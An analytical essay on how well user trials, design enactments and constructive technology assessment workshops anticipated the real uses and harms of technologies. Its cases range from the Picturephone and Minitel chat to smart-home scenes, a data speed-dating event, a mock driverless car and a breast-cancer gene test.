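A planner who knew the American precedents could have guessed before the Strasbourg trial that French households would want to talk to each other online. Researchers on the ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, had made email its most popular use by the early 1970s, and in 1980 the American company CompuServe opened a live chat service to its home customers. The Strasbourg trial added evidence from ordinary French users, on the planned equipment, early enough for businesses to act on it. It also helped make chat popular, since the later services imitated Gretel.

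### How video calls became ordinary

Companies kept trying to sell video telephones for decades. By 1986 AT&T offered picture calls only from hotel conference rooms that customers booked in advance, as the Los Angeles Times' *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect* (1986) reported. A $1,500 home videophone failed in 1992. Video calls spread when people no longer had to buy anything for them. Skype offered them free between computers from 2006, Apple built them into the iPhone in 2010, and in 2020 the pandemic forced offices, schools and families to start using them within weeks.

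A trial could have shown part of this. Price is the easiest part to test, because a company can subsidise the trial, as the DGT did. Researchers can also imitate mass adoption by equipping a whole circle of people who already call each other, such as a family spread over several cities. AT&T tried this only with colleagues. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, reviewed later field trials in which people kept using video phones and found new uses for them, including keeping an eye on what colleagues were doing. It correctly predicted that people at home would use them mainly for routine social calls.

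Changed habits are much harder to act out. Volunteers in 1964 could not have behaved like people who had carried a phone with a camera for ten years, or who had spent a spring in lockdown, forbidden to visit their parents. A perfect trial might have shown that families would love free video calls, but the finding would still have been useless to AT&T because each video call took as much network capacity as hundreds of voice calls.

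The critics also made an error, in thinking that the discomfort of being seen would always outweigh the benefit of video calls. Noll wrote in 1992 that people did not want video telephones, and *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* later concluded that the newspaper columnists who had objected on grounds of privacy were "right after all". The critics were right about their own time and about the discomfort, which still leads people to switch their cameras off.

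### Scoring the two cases

| What the exercise suggested | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Picturephone: businesses would pay for it, with 100,000 sets by 1975 | A few hundred sets | False alarm |
| Picturephone: nearly half of visitors had a use for it at home | No home market for about 40 years | False alarm for any date AT&T could plan for |
| Picturephone: many people would not want to be seen | They avoided it, and callers still hide their picture | Hit |
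| Picturephone: newcomers wanted to show papers and goods | Fax met the need, and later screen sharing | Hit |
| Minitel: people would chat if they could | Chat became a large paid industry | Hit |
| Minitel: nobody foresaw that chat would overload the network | It brought down the network in 1985 | Miss |
| Minitel: nobody foresaw paid hosts in the chat rooms | Some services hired staff to pose as receptive women | Miss |

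The Picturephone trials contained better information than the forecasts did, because Molnar discounted the reactions that proved right and the company believed ones that proved wrong. But the right reactions are easy to pick out in hindsight, which a manager in 1969 didn't have.

The Strasbourg trial did not reveal two of Minitel's later problems, network overload and paid hosts posing as women, because it lacked Minitel's scale and commercial incentives. A few users on a newspaper's computer could not overload a national network, and there was no reason to hire people to pose as women until users paid by the minute to chat with them. Per-minute billing made dependence profitable because services earned more the longer they kept lonely people typing. Since the trial's operator earned nothing from long conversations, the trial could show that people enjoyed chat, but not what companies would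 do to prolong it.

The two cases are a poor sample because they are famous for their surprising endings. Britain, West Germany and the United States also tried videotex with real users, but most of these efforts faded and few people retell what their users did with them. If users often repurposed the service in trials that led nowhere, the repurposing in Strasbourg was weaker evidence of coming success than it now looks. There must also be many surveys that correctly found people would like a product that went on to sell. Surveys sometimes underestimate interest, too. In 1971 a marketing study that AT&T commissioned concluded that there was no market for mobile phones at any price.

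## A smart home made of foam board and a dating event with personal data

AT&T could ask people about the Picturephone because it had already built one. In the mid-2000s, a design group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know what working parents would think of a smart home that followed the family's plans and offered to help, but no such house existed. Building one would have meant choosing a single design and spending years on it before learning whether families could tolerate living in it. Instead, the group put up white foam board walls in a conference room and asked each parent to act out nine scenes in two hours.

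Davidoff, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Rapidly Exploring Application Design Through Speed Dating*, named their method after the events where single people meet a series of strangers for a few minutes each. People at these events learn little about any one stranger but leave with a clearer idea of what they want. The group hoped that brief encounters with many possible houses would work the same way, and would reveal any fatal objection before anyone wrote software. These scenes were the first user enactments.

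### From a hundred ideas to a few scenes

The designers start from fieldwork, in this case with families where both parents worked. They think up about 100 products that might help, sort them into themes and discard most of them. They keep an idea if it meets a need they saw in the fieldwork, raises an important question and can readily be acted out in a room. They write up the remaining ten or so as stories, then improvise them among themselves to find social difficulties that the written versions don't show. After cutting more ideas, they collect props and rehearse with volunteers until they have a script for the researchers. The participant gets a situation and a task but no lines.

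Much of the rehearsal goes into deciding how much to tell the participant. When Odom and colleagues later built a teenager's bedroom, they first gave too little direction, and volunteers kept asking what they should be doing. The team then wrote a much fuller script, and volunteers tried to guess the answer the researchers wanted. It worked better to open with an easy scene, give people a familiar task such as studying for an exam, and have an actor playing a friend mention the new technology, then move on if the volunteer did not take up the subject. The designers knew the balance was right when volunteers stopped asking whether they had done well and began to criticise the product.

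For the parents' house, the team drew a fridge and a dryer on a whiteboard and left a laundry basket in the hallway. A researcher spoke as the house or made approving noises, and the team changed its "screens" by moving sticky notes. It seems not to have mattered much that the set was obviously fake. In a similar foam kitchen, fathers who learned that their wives had to work late, and that they would have to make dinner, began to sweat over the plastic food. A stressful situation familiar from home can apparently make up for a poor set. The teenager's bedroom was harder to stage. It needed second-hand furniture, posters and a deliberate mess, and it still felt awkward until the researchers played pop music in the background.

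### Scenes from a helpful house

Davidoff and colleagues count 16 parents in the first study, while Odom and colleagues, writing five years later, count 18. They also disagree about whether the children in the scenes were fictional or the parents' own, but they agree on what happened.

In the carpool scene, a parent pretends to cook dinner, knowing that they must soon collect one child while their spouse collects the other. The parent's own mobile phone rings, and a researcher playing the spouse says that work will run late, then hangs up before the parent can argue. The house has overheard the call and offers to help. In one version, it has already arranged a lift with a neighbour. In another, it asks friends for the favour and relays their replies. In the mildest, it only lists who is free.

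The designers made no firm prediction, but they suspected that a house that asks outsiders for favours goes too far. They chose a moment when parents should have been most tempted by help, and many still disliked the idea. One said, "I would never say no to my friends without personal contact", and a mother wanted to hear why a neighbour had refused, in case she could push a little. Yet parents were happy for the house to be curt between husband and wife. One wanted it to decide by itself which of them had more time to collect their daughter.

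In another scene, the house interrupts a tired parent to say how hard they have worked. In the version that Odom and colleagues describe, it adds that they deserve a glass of wine. The designers expected parents to reject the scene because praise from a computer would seem empty. More than three quarters of the parents responded warmly, and half stopped what they were doing to express something close to shocked gratitude. Parents explained that they could do a chore correctly 100 times without anyone noticing, but a child would always remember the day they packed the wrong water bottle. The proportion may be inflated, because the voice was a researcher's and most people thank a person who praises them, but it is hard to attribute the gratitude to manners alone.

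The designers also misjudged which reminders parents would want. Parents had liked storyboards in which the house helped them find a child's sports kit, so the designers expected them to welcome a house that told them a clean football uniform was in the dryer. Parents said the house should tell the child instead, because they wanted their children to learn to pack their own bags, even if that meant sometimes forgetting things. But they were glad to have the house tell them to deliver a forgotten school lunch, because the child would otherwise go hungry.

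The second study involved 12 families with teenagers. The team wanted to get parents and children talking, so the house taught them French words for food while they cooked together. The first parent treated it as a lesson, the children resented being taught, and soon nobody was speaking. Seeing one family was enough to show the designers the problem. They rearranged the dining chairs into a pretend car and, a day later, tried a quiz about films the family had seen and holidays they had taken, rigged so that the children would usually win. The next families talked and enjoyed it. A big advantage of foam board is that designers can replace a bad idea in a day, whereas a company that had built the French tutor would have been tempted to defend it.

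### Dropping the list of risks

For the first study, the designers decided in advance that three factors would determine whether parents accepted help: the child's activity (football, ballet or school), its stage (starting, routine or disrupted) and how much the house did without asking. Combining three settings of each factor gave 27 scenes. Each of the 16 parents played nine scenes, so about five people saw each scene. That is far too few to compare scenes statistically, and Davidoff and colleagues say the method cannot provide "experimental discrimination or predictive power".

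The more serious problem was that the designers had chosen the wrong factors. Parents cared whether a favour came from inside or outside the household, and whether a reminder would take away a child's chance to learn responsibility, but neither factor was on the list. The designers noticed both only by comparing reactions to scenes they had meant to be similar, such as the uniform and the lunch. They didn't find out how much initiative a house should take, which was one of the study's aims.

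Dropping this grid after one study made sense for a team looking for a product worth building, but it makes the work less useful to anyone looking for harm. A list at least records which dangers a team looked for. Without one, if no participant mentions stalking, a later reader can't tell whether the scenes gave participants any occasion to mention it.

The study changed the group's plans. Reminding parents had seemed the obvious product, but afterwards the designers wanted to help children take responsibility and let parents choose when to step in. Odom and colleagues say the first two studies eventually led to three years of work on a smart calendar.

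### Technology nobody is supposed to notice

In another scene from the family study, a parent cleaned the kitchen while picture frames around the room changed to show a past holiday and a child dancing ballet. The designers hoped to remind parents of what the family enjoyed, as a contrast to reminders about chores. Most participants kept cleaning and took little notice.

This is a basic weakness of the method. A short scene has to direct people's attention, or nothing happens in it, but a background device is supposed to work without getting much attention. The picture frame is no longer in the background once the researcher points to it, yet the participant may never see it if the researcher says nothing. A scene also lasts only a few minutes, while a family that lived with the frames for a month might glance at them a hundred times and feel something about them.

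*Engaging Teens in Dialogue on Potential Technological Futures with User Enactments* (Odom, Zimmerman and Forlizzi, 2016) describes the same process for the teenagers' bedroom. The team cut 94 ideas to 12 and then to five scenes, which 14 teenagers aged 14 to 17 acted out in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes.

| Scene | What the designers expected | How most teenagers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Wall screens rearrange themselves when a friend walks in, and show photos from before the two met | The old photos would bother them | They disliked the automatic display, which felt like a fake version of them, but wanted even older photos |
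| A quilt shows unread messages, and the teenager wakes up under new ones | Strong dislike | They went through the motions |
| A playlist from a boyfriend or girlfriend appears with photos and listening records | No firm expectation | They liked seeing the work that went into the gift |
| Postcards arrive that summarise their online life two years earlier | Discomfort at prying too far back | They wanted to go further back, though a few feared reminders of old quarrels |
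| Screens show separate profiles for family, school friends, team and church | Discomfort at seeing themselves split up | They found it useful and manageable |

The designers were wrong wherever they had a firm expectation. This record probably overstates how often they were wrong, since researchers have more to write about when a scene surprises them. The last scene also shows that stand-ins can mislead. University students who played the teenagers in rehearsal disliked the separate profiles, as the designers had expected. If the team had stopped there, it would have recorded its prediction as confirmed. The real teenagers' different reaction should not have been a complete surprise, because the team's earlier interviews in real bedrooms had found teenagers showing different sides of themselves to different audiences.

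The quilt scene bears most directly on dependence. The designers wanted to find the point at which constant connection became unpleasant, so they had teenagers wake up under a quilt with their messages on it. The pretend night lasted about 30 seconds, which is too short for anyone to lose sleep or develop a habit of checking. In the interviews afterwards, teenagers did talk about how distracting notifications had become, but they could do so because they had already lived with them. They were also franker in the studio than teenagers had been at home, where a parent might be listening.

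### Household assistants in 2025 and 2026

Some of the capabilities acted out in the Pittsburgh house now exist. Amazon released the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests, in 2014, and for years people used such speakers mainly for music, timers, weather and lights. In 2025 Amazon and Google began moving their household assistants to language models, which can hold a conversation and carry out errands. Amazon promotes its version, Alexa+, for jobs such as adding school dates to the family calendar, booking a restaurant table and finding someone to repair an oven.

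These uses fit the line that parents drew in the foam house. The assistant coordinates the household and deals with businesses, and people mostly still ask their friends for favours themselves. This is weak support for the scenes, because companies would probably have started with businesses whatever parents thought, since restaurants have booking systems and neighbours don't. People have also found a compromise that was missing from the carpool scene, which is to have a chatbot draft the message to a neighbour, then edit it and send it under their own name. The three versions of the scene varied how much the house did without asking, but in all of them the parent either let the house approach the neighbour or made the request unaided.

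The scene with the picture frames did worse. Household assistants with screens now commonly show family photos when idle, so the method could not test one of their most ordinary functions.

The compliment scene looks more important now than it did in 2007. It showed that tired people will accept praise from a machine that cannot know whether the praise is true, long before companies sold flattering chatbots and people began to worry about them. The designers took the result to mean that family members should thank one another more, and they concluded, reasonably, that a house should not give emotional support. They did not present the result as a warning, and a two-hour session could not have shown whether anyone would come to rely on the praise.

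The scenes did not reveal the risk of misuse within the family. People have since used smart locks, cameras and thermostats to spy on and harass partners, sometimes after moving out. None of the scenes the team describes gave one family member a reason to use the house against another. The participants were volunteers who came to talk about busy schedules, and the worst thing the spouse, played by a researcher, did was work late.

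### Eleven single people and their graphs

Elsden and colleagues, who object to how little freedom such scripted scenes leave, had tried something at Newcastle University with more at stake. They wondered how people would talk about the data that phones and fitness trackers collect once it became an ordinary part of life, including what they would boast about, hide and joke about. People are poor at predicting in an interview what jokes they would make. *Metadating* (Elsden, Nissen and colleagues, 2016) describes the real speed-dating evening that the researchers held to find out.

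The researchers advertised the event for six weeks. Twenty-six people expressed interest, 17 said they would come, and 11 came, seven men and four women aged 22 to 40. A week beforehand, each received a blank "data profile" printed on good card. One page was for numbers such as heart rate, walking pace and the furthest distance they had been from home, and two more had empty graphs and charts for anything they wanted to record. On a Saturday in December 2014, the participants drank wine in a softly lit room on campus, and every man dated every woman for four minutes, which made 28 dates. The researchers recorded the conversations and interviewed some of the participants months later.

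At the dating event, people drew data about their sleep, steps and cake, as well as calls to their mothers, optimism about building a bicycle and, in one case, a year of sex. Many guessed or invented the figures. One admitted, "I completely made it all up", but most insisted that the result still represented them. They reasoned that last week's true figures might be untypical, so an invented normal week would represent them more fairly. Those who stuck to accurate records found the event harder. One apologised for a sparse profile, and a keen self-tracker's profile was so detailed that it was difficult to take in during a four-minute date.

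The data worked best as a conversation starter when it was incomplete. One woman's profile gave "11,732 miles" as her furthest distance from home, so a man asked where that was, and she told him about Dunedin in New Zealand. Couples compared shoe sizes and hair length as if playing a card game. One person seemed embarrassed by something on their profile and steered the conversation away from it whenever it came up.

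Elsden and colleagues could say they were not forecasting anything because it did not matter to them whether anyone ever built such a dating service. They wanted real conversations about data, and they got them. One couple who met that night were still together when the paper came out in 2017.

### Why real stakes change behaviour

Parents lose nothing by accepting or declining the foam house's carpool, because no child is waiting and no neighbour will be annoyed. Their answers therefore show what they think is proper, and they may behave differently when a child really is waiting. On a date, whatever someone says about their drinking affects a person whose good opinion they want, and that person can ask a follow-up question. Participants embellished, apologised and changed the subject because there was somebody to impress. Designers of data services need to know about these behaviours, which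 people rarely show to a researcher in an interview.

However, the stakes came from the dating rather than the technology. Elsden and colleagues concede that much of the talk might have been similar if people had brought five personal objects instead. The most interesting finding, that people felt entitled to invent their data, also depended on pen and paper. A commercial service would more likely take the figures straight from a phone, so users who wanted to look better would have to choose what to show or trick the sensor. We can't know from the trial which they would do. Of the 26 people curious enough to sign up, 15 never came, so those who found the idea off-putting are probably missing.

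Ethics also limits how far researchers can raise the stakes. They can arrange a date that might go well, but they can't strand a child or give a jealous ex-partner access to someone's records. In a later project by the same researchers, two engaged couples met a "wedding datagrapher", an invented professional who would record data at a wedding as a photographer takes pictures, and chose what they wanted collected. They were rewarded with something gentler than a date, a printed magazine article about their imagined wedding. Events with something pleasant at stake are useful for studying enthusiasm and embarrassment, but they reveal little about malice.

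Teachers have used the approach to help designers think about AI. In *Grasping AI*, Murray-Rust, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) gave 100 design students in Delft nine short exercises, some of them based on speculative enactment. They report that the exercises made questions of privacy, consent and autonomy more tangible. Their evidence is what the students wrote and said afterwards, so it is about how designers think, not how users will behave.

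### Riding in a car that does not move

The newest work tries to give participants both more control and a more convincing set. In *Beyond Driving*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what people would do in a car that needs no driver. Their nine participants included a student athlete of 22, a retired man of 70 and a student with a mobility impairment. Each kept a diary for a week of their journeys and what happened before and after them. Each then wrote three future journeys, describing what happened before and after the ride but leaving the ride itself blank. They acted out two of these in a mock-up cabin surrounded by screens, on which the researchers projected streets with the weather, traffic and time of day in the script. The researchers call this mixed reality because it combines physical seats with a virtual city. Participants could put down a blank card wherever they wanted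 a device that the car lacked, and they used 56 cards. Afterwards they watched themselves on video and explained what they had been doing.

Because participants wrote their own scripts, this study answers part of Elsden's complaint about user enactments. It also brought out behaviour they had not scripted. Several gripped their seats and leaned back when the projected street sped up, although they knew the cabin was standing still. Some said in interviews that they trusted driverless cars completely, yet looked tense and watchful during the ride, which a questionnaire would not have recorded. A woman on her way to hospital put on calming music, watched the scenery and saved her messages for when the car stopped, because reading in motion made her sick. Chen and colleagues conclude that people will do a series of activities in such cars, and that the series depends on where they have come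 from and what awaits them.

The participants also raised social questions without much prompting. One called the cabin "neither private nor public", since strangers could not see in but a company or government might be watching. The student with the impairment, who had experienced frightening encounters on buses, said that "cameras cannot compare to the sense of security provided by a person". These remarks came from the participants' past experience of buses and taxis, which the cabin gave them a reason to bring up.

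But nothing went wrong in the cabin, and participants complained that the virtual journeys lacked unexpected events. Everyone rode alone, so nobody met a drunk passenger. Nobody found the seat filthy or had a reason to do anything they would not want on video. Some of this no longer needs acting out, because driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Researchers could check there whether people really do yoga or hold client meetings on the way to work. The cabin is more useful for studying how people might use a private driverless car as a spare room, as one participant proposed, because hardly anyone owns such a car yet.

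Several participants came out of the cabin more favourable to driverless cars than they went in. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it may reduce people's fear of the unknown, but it is a defect for anyone using an enactment to look for harm. A smooth ride past sunny projected streets promotes the cars as well as testing reactions to them, and a better projection promotes them more effectively. Johnson's video of the listening typewriter had a similar effect on its viewers.

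## Constructive technology assessment: nanotechnology workshops and a breast-cancer test

The passengers in the mock-up driverless car wrote their own journeys, but no carmaker was there to hear what they said about privacy and safety. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) brings developers together with users, critics and officials, and everyone takes part as themselves.

### From predicting effects to changing designs

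In 1984 the Dutch government asked technology assessors to help people work out what they needed from a new technology, and to feed the answers into decisions as the technology developed. Until then, experts had mostly estimated the consequences of technologies that others had already designed. In 1986 the government founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), where much of the early work on constructive technology assessment (CTA) took place.

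In his encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Schot blames the failures of the older approach on a division of labour. Laboratories develop technologies without having to consider social effects, and regulators try to limit the damage once the products are in use. Nobody is responsible for designing with those effects in mind. CTA is meant to fill this gap, and Schot and Rip identify three general strategies for doing so.

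The first strategy is technology forcing, in which an authority demands something that existing products can't do. In 1990, California ordered large carmakers to make a share of their sales emission-free within eight years, and left them to work out how. The second is strategic niche management, in which a sponsor shelters a new technology from the market while makers and users learn about it together, as in town trials of electric vehicles. France's free Minitel terminals worked in much the same way. The third is to create meeting places for developers and critics, which Schot and Rip call "loci for alignment". These matter most here because people use them to play through a future before it arrives.

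Schot proposes three criteria for judging CTA. Anticipation means that participants consider possible social effects early and keep doing so. Reflexivity means that they realise a choice about the design is also a choice about its social effects. Social learning has two levels. People may learn how to meet an existing demand better, as when a consumer panel asks for a faster car, or they may come to question the demand itself, as when the panel asks whether the town needs so many cars.

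None of these criteria requires correct predictions. Schot accepts that technologies develop unpredictably and, much like Collingridge, recommends designs that people can alter later. But he also makes a claim about results, since he expects CTA to lead to products with fewer harmful effects.

### The first Dutch projects

Schot's own review of the 1990s projects is mixed. In the PRISMA project, NOTA encouraged firms to adopt cleaner production methods. Some firms began measuring their environmental impact, and ministries put more emphasis on preventing pollution than on filtering it. But the firms preferred small, easy changes and did not discuss more radical designs with environmental groups or users. In 1992 an evaluation concluded that NOTA should concentrate on Parliament and public debate. The organisation, renamed the Rathenau Institute, then did little CTA.

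The project with the clearest effect on firms was about meat substitutes. Consumer and environmental groups, supermarkets, universities, ministries and food companies met three times to discuss new protein foods. The discussions showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which helped to redirect their research. Several firms and universities also started new research programmes. The warning was a good one, since people still often complain about the taste and texture of meat substitutes. However, participants never discussed what people value about meat, and the companies stopped using CTA once the research began.

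In 1996 the Dutch cabinet opened the planning of a new Rotterdam harbour to public discussion. Schot counts this as CTA in practice, although nobody called it that. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed away until the discussion was over, and 71 percent of the participants surveyed said citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government decided to build the harbour, but it also agreed to study some of the consequences further and to see whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot believes it would not have agreed to this without the open discussion.

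### Fifty people and a laboratory on a chip

A lab-on-a-chip is a small device that moves fluids such as blood through very fine channels and analyses them, so that a doctor or patient could get a result on the spot. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, describes a CTA project that he ran on the device's medical uses between May 2005 and February 2006. The project was part of NanoNed, a joint nanotechnology programme of eight Dutch research institutes.

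Van Merkerk first gave participants two three-page texts, one on the history of the field and one on the science, so that an insurer would not arrive at a workshop knowing far less than an engineer. He then interviewed people individually for an hour or two and helped each of them build a sociotechnical scenario. The 54 resulting scenarios described medical lab-on-a-chip devices in 2010 and, where possible, at a later date, along with the technical, economic, political and cultural forces that would help or hinder them. Finally, 50 people each attended one of four afternoon workshops.

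Van Merkerk varied the four workshops to find out which design worked best. Two consisted of insiders, mainly scientists and companies. The other two also included health professionals, policymakers, a health insurer and a venture capitalist. In one workshop of each type, participants presented their scenarios for the others to discuss. In the other, the group voted on which issues to discuss from a list of the points where the 54 scenarios differed most.

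Thirteen people came to the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006. They entered their votes and ideas on computers, and each had three votes to divide among ten issues. The question of what the "real" market would be in 2010 got the most votes, eight. The desirability of self-testing got five, and privacy and the availability of genetic information got none.

The group talked for half an hour about who would buy the devices. They then discussed why useful medical products so often fail to reach patients, and someone suggested forming small coalitions to develop, use and pay for trial projects. They brainstormed more than 50 possible products and scored their favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. At the end they filled in a questionnaire.

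In the mixed workshops, participants could question people they rarely met. One health professional said that at home it was impossible to reach the right person at an insurance company. In the insider workshops, participants had to guess what an insurer or a family doctor would say.

Two months later, van Merkerk's project followed up with telephone interviews. The interviewer asked for examples and checked whether each change was due to the project. Some figures in the table are shares of all participants, calculated from the percentages van Merkerk gives for subgroups.

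| When | What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the workshop | Interested in follow-up activities | 98% |
| Right after the workshop | Expected it to affect their work | Over 70% |
| Two months later | Would change their scenario, at least in details | 85% |
| Two months later | Now considered more groups or more aspects | 75% |
| Two months later | Saw collaboration differently | About half |
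| Two months later | Had changed their strategy in some way | About one in five |
| Two months later | Had started something new | A few people |

The few new actions were mostly appointments with other participants or further work on an idea within someone's own organisation. None linked insiders with outsiders, although bringing those groups together was a main reason for holding mixed workshops. One scientist had left with many plans for new research proposals but hadn't written them.

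Van Merkerk gives several reasons. People feel free in a workshop, then go back to deadlines and existing commitments. A scientist with projects already running can change direction only when the next one starts, so some effects might appear later. He also cites research suggesting that people from different professions mostly give each other ways of seeing a problem, and rely on their own colleagues for practical solutions. These explanations are plausible, but they would fit equally well if the workshops never had any effect on what people did.

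The figures for learning are also weaker than they look, because participants reported on themselves to the project that had organised the workshops, and there was no comparison group. Changing a detail in a scenario is weak evidence of learning, since anyone in a fast-moving field might do so after six months. Better evidence comes from participants who named something specific they had learned. Nine, from different workshops, said they now understood the importance of health insurers, and two had learned that saving time in hospitals could be a strong reason to buy the devices.

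Van Merkerk also found almost no effect on anticipation, the first of Schot's criteria. Hardly anyone who changed their scenario did so because of longer-term developments. He judged that participants learned more in the mixed workshops than in the insider ones. The least productive was the insider workshop with presented scenarios, where one participant spent a whole round attacking a presenter's scenario. With only four workshops, that one participant could account for the result.

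The voting shows that a workshop about getting a product to market is likely to overlook the risk that someone might sell it before it works. Most of the 13 participants had a professional interest in whether the devices would sell, and the group spent the afternoon on markets, payment and cooperation. They mentioned the need for validation, but as an obstacle for developers rather than a protection for patients. A decade later the American company Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, became the field's best-known scandal because its devices gave patients unreliable results.

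### The waiting game over food packaging

Later NanoNed workshops used scenarios written by the organisers. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) explains how to prepare such workshops, with nanotechnology in food packaging as the example. Researchers hoped that tiny particles of clay or silver would keep food fresh, and that sensors would show when it had spoiled. Firms worried that consumers would object, and Friends of the Earth had already raised concerns about silver particles.

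Before writing anything, te Kulve and Rip studied who depended on whom. They found what they call a waiting game, in which regulators were waiting for firms to bring out products, while firms were putting off spending on research until regulators said what the rules would be. Large retailers could effectively decide which products reached the shops, so a workshop without them would leave out the people with the most power over the outcome.

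They used this to write three scenarios. In "Little Nano", nobody acts. Research institutes turn to work with quicker returns, and the big promises fade. In "Regulation Helps", pressure from policymakers and campaigners leads to rules, which reassure shoppers and retailers. Large firms proceed cautiously, but the rules burden small ones. In "Thresholds are passed", a few entrepreneurs persuade critical campaign groups to join a platform by offering them influence over the products. Firms hope the groups' presence will make the products acceptable, and pharmaceutical companies join when the results look promising.

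Unlike a forecast, these scenarios start from an existing deadlock and describe what would follow if one group acted. A retailer who reads them can see that waiting is also a decision, and what it leads to. Te Kulve and Rip say that parts of all three might happen at once, which is sensible but makes the scenarios very hard to prove wrong.

The organisers used detailed versions in a workshop in early 2009. They held almost twenty CTA workshops within NanoNed and reported that the less successful ones were those in which participants had little at stake.

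### Voting on the future of a breast-cancer test

The 70-gene signature, sold as MammaPrint, measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour to estimate whether the cancer will spread. A woman at low risk might safely avoid chemotherapy. Dutch researchers expected the usual series of trials to take at least eight to ten years, so in 2004 they began a controlled introduction of the test, accompanied by CTA. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* (Retèl, Joore and colleagues, 2012) cites Buxton's law, a medical version of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that it always seems too early to assess a technology until it is too late.

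To turn experts' stories about the breast-cancer test's future into numbers, the researchers wrote ten "what if" scenarios and sent them as a questionnaire to genomics experts and breast-cancer specialists in a European research network. They then revised the scenarios and took them to a workshop of 80 surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiotherapists, who voted on whether each was likely or unlikely to happen within ten years.

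All the voters expected some doctors to wait for the results of MINDACT, a large trial of the test. Ninety percent expected the test to become easier to use, and the same share expected it to enter national guidelines and reach every suitable patient. Sixty percent thought a rival test, Oncotype DX, would win the competition, and only 5 percent thought regulation would decide it.

These percentages are shares of votes, not probabilities. If all 80 experts had thought that something had a 55 percent chance of happening, the vote would have been 100 percent. Retèl and colleagues used the votes only to pick the five most popular scenarios, which they reduced to three quantities: how often the test failed for technical reasons, how often doctors ignored its result, and how many eligible patients were tested. The values for 2005 came from a Dutch study of 427 patients. The researchers assumed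 the values for 2010 and 2020, based on the workshop.

They put these values into a model that compared the test with Adjuvant! Online, software that estimates risk from ordinary clinical information. The model followed simulated 50-year-old patients for 20 years. Each year a patient could stay free of disease, relapse, develop distant metastases or die. If the test failed, or the doctor ignored it, the patient got the treatment the software recommended.

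The model measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The researchers divided the extra cost of the test by the extra QALYs and compared the result with a limit of €30,000 per QALY.

| Year | Failed tests | Results ignored | Uptake | Extra QALYs per patient | Extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 27% | 35% | 3% | 0.0010 | €1,940 | €1.9 million |
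| 2010 | 20% | 26% | 50% | 0.0728 | €1,630 | €22,388 |
| 2020 | 8% | 8% | 92% | 0.1492 | €1,171 | €7,853 |

The 8 percent failure rate for 2020 comes from the paper's tables, but its text gives 14 percent. On these figures the test was poor value in 2005 and good value by 2010. To allow for uncertainty, the model drew its inputs at random 1,000 times. The test was under the limit in 56 percent of the draws for 2010 and 73 percent for 2020. Uptake mattered far more than the other two quantities, so Retèl and colleagues suggest informing doctors and patients to increase uptake.

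That conclusion seems to come from the accounting. The test's cost-effectiveness for one woman shouldn't depend on how many other women have it, unless the price falls with volume. Yet when the researchers changed only uptake, from 3 to 50 percent, the cost per QALY fell from €1.9 million to €26,145.

This may be because the model charged for almost every eligible patient but counted benefits only for those tested. In the paper, cutting failures from 27 to 8 percent with uptake still at 3 percent raised the average cost by €445 per patient. If the model had charged only for the women who had the test, each additional successful test would have cost over €75,000, which seems implausible. Charging for almost everyone would make any test look like very poor value when uptake is low, so the improvement between 2005 and 2010 would be little help in deciding whether a hospital should buy it.

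### What happened to the 70-gene test

Retèl and colleagues could check only one of their assumptions against later evidence. In the pilot phase of MINDACT, doctors ignored the test result in only 5 percent of the cases where it conflicted with the clinical assessment. This rate was lower than the researchers had assumed even for 2020, though they note that doctors in a trial may be more likely to follow the result than doctors elsewhere. Their 2012 paper gives no observed uptake for 2010 to compare with the assumed 50 percent. The rest of the comparison here is not theirs, because the main events came after the paper.

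The MINDACT trial, which enrolled nearly 6,700 women, reported in 2016. The key group was women whom clinical assessment put at high risk and the 70-gene test put at low risk. Of the women in this group who went without chemotherapy, 94.7 percent were alive with no distant spread after five years, about 1.5 percentage points fewer than among those who had it. Supporters thought the result showed that many women could avoid chemotherapy. Sceptics replied that the trial couldn't rule out a small benefit from the treatment. Longer follow-up, published in 2021, found a difference of about five points at eight years among women aged 50 or younger and almost none among older women.

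In 2018 the Dutch National Health Care Institute, which rules on what basic health insurance must cover, decided that the test did not meet the required standard of evidence. The experts' scenario of universal use within ten years was therefore too optimistic, and uptake could not reach 92 percent by 2020.

The experts' other predictions had mixed results. Ninety percent expected a new way of preserving tissue to replace formalin and increase use of the test. Instead, the test's maker adapted it to formalin-preserved tissue, which hospitals already had. The prediction that doctors would wait for the trial was reasonable but easy, since many were already waiting. Sixty percent of the experts thought each of the two scenarios about rival tests was likely. Those scenarios deserved more attention, but they were not among the five that Retèl and colleagues picked. Rival tests that worked on ordinary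 stored tissue did reach the market, and Oncotype DX became the more widely used test internationally.

A larger problem was that the experts never considered an ambiguous result from MINDACT, one that supporters and insurers could read differently. None of the ten scenarios included such a result, and the model assumed a positive one. Anyone planning for the test's future should have asked what insurers would do about a small difference in survival. The researchers had a good opportunity to ask, because the Dutch health insurance board funded the study.

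The choice of experts probably contributed. Retèl and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 80 already worked with the test, and that more reluctant doctors might have voted differently. They also disclose that van Harten, one of the five researchers, was an unpaid member of the supervisory board of Agendia, which makes the test. Enthusiastic early users know a technology's practical problems well, but they are likely to underestimate other people's objections.

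### What critics say about CTA

The most common criticism is that the workshops don't commit anyone to anything. Te Kulve and Rip cite an evaluation of British projects in which members of the public discussed nanotechnology with scientists. The two groups understood each other better afterwards, but the discussions had no clear link to government decisions. Te Kulve and Rip agree that such exercises were too loose. They think organisers should prepare better, by inviting people with the power to act and choosing a moment when those people have something at stake.

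This is good advice, but van Merkerk largely followed it and still almost nothing happened. He had companies, an insurer and an investor in the room, discussing the future of their products. The meat-substitute project probably did better because its participants had to agree on minimum standards for a product, which gave the firms something definite to work on. A workshop could also ask each company to name one decision it will review and to report back in six months. Some companies would decline to come, which would also be informative.

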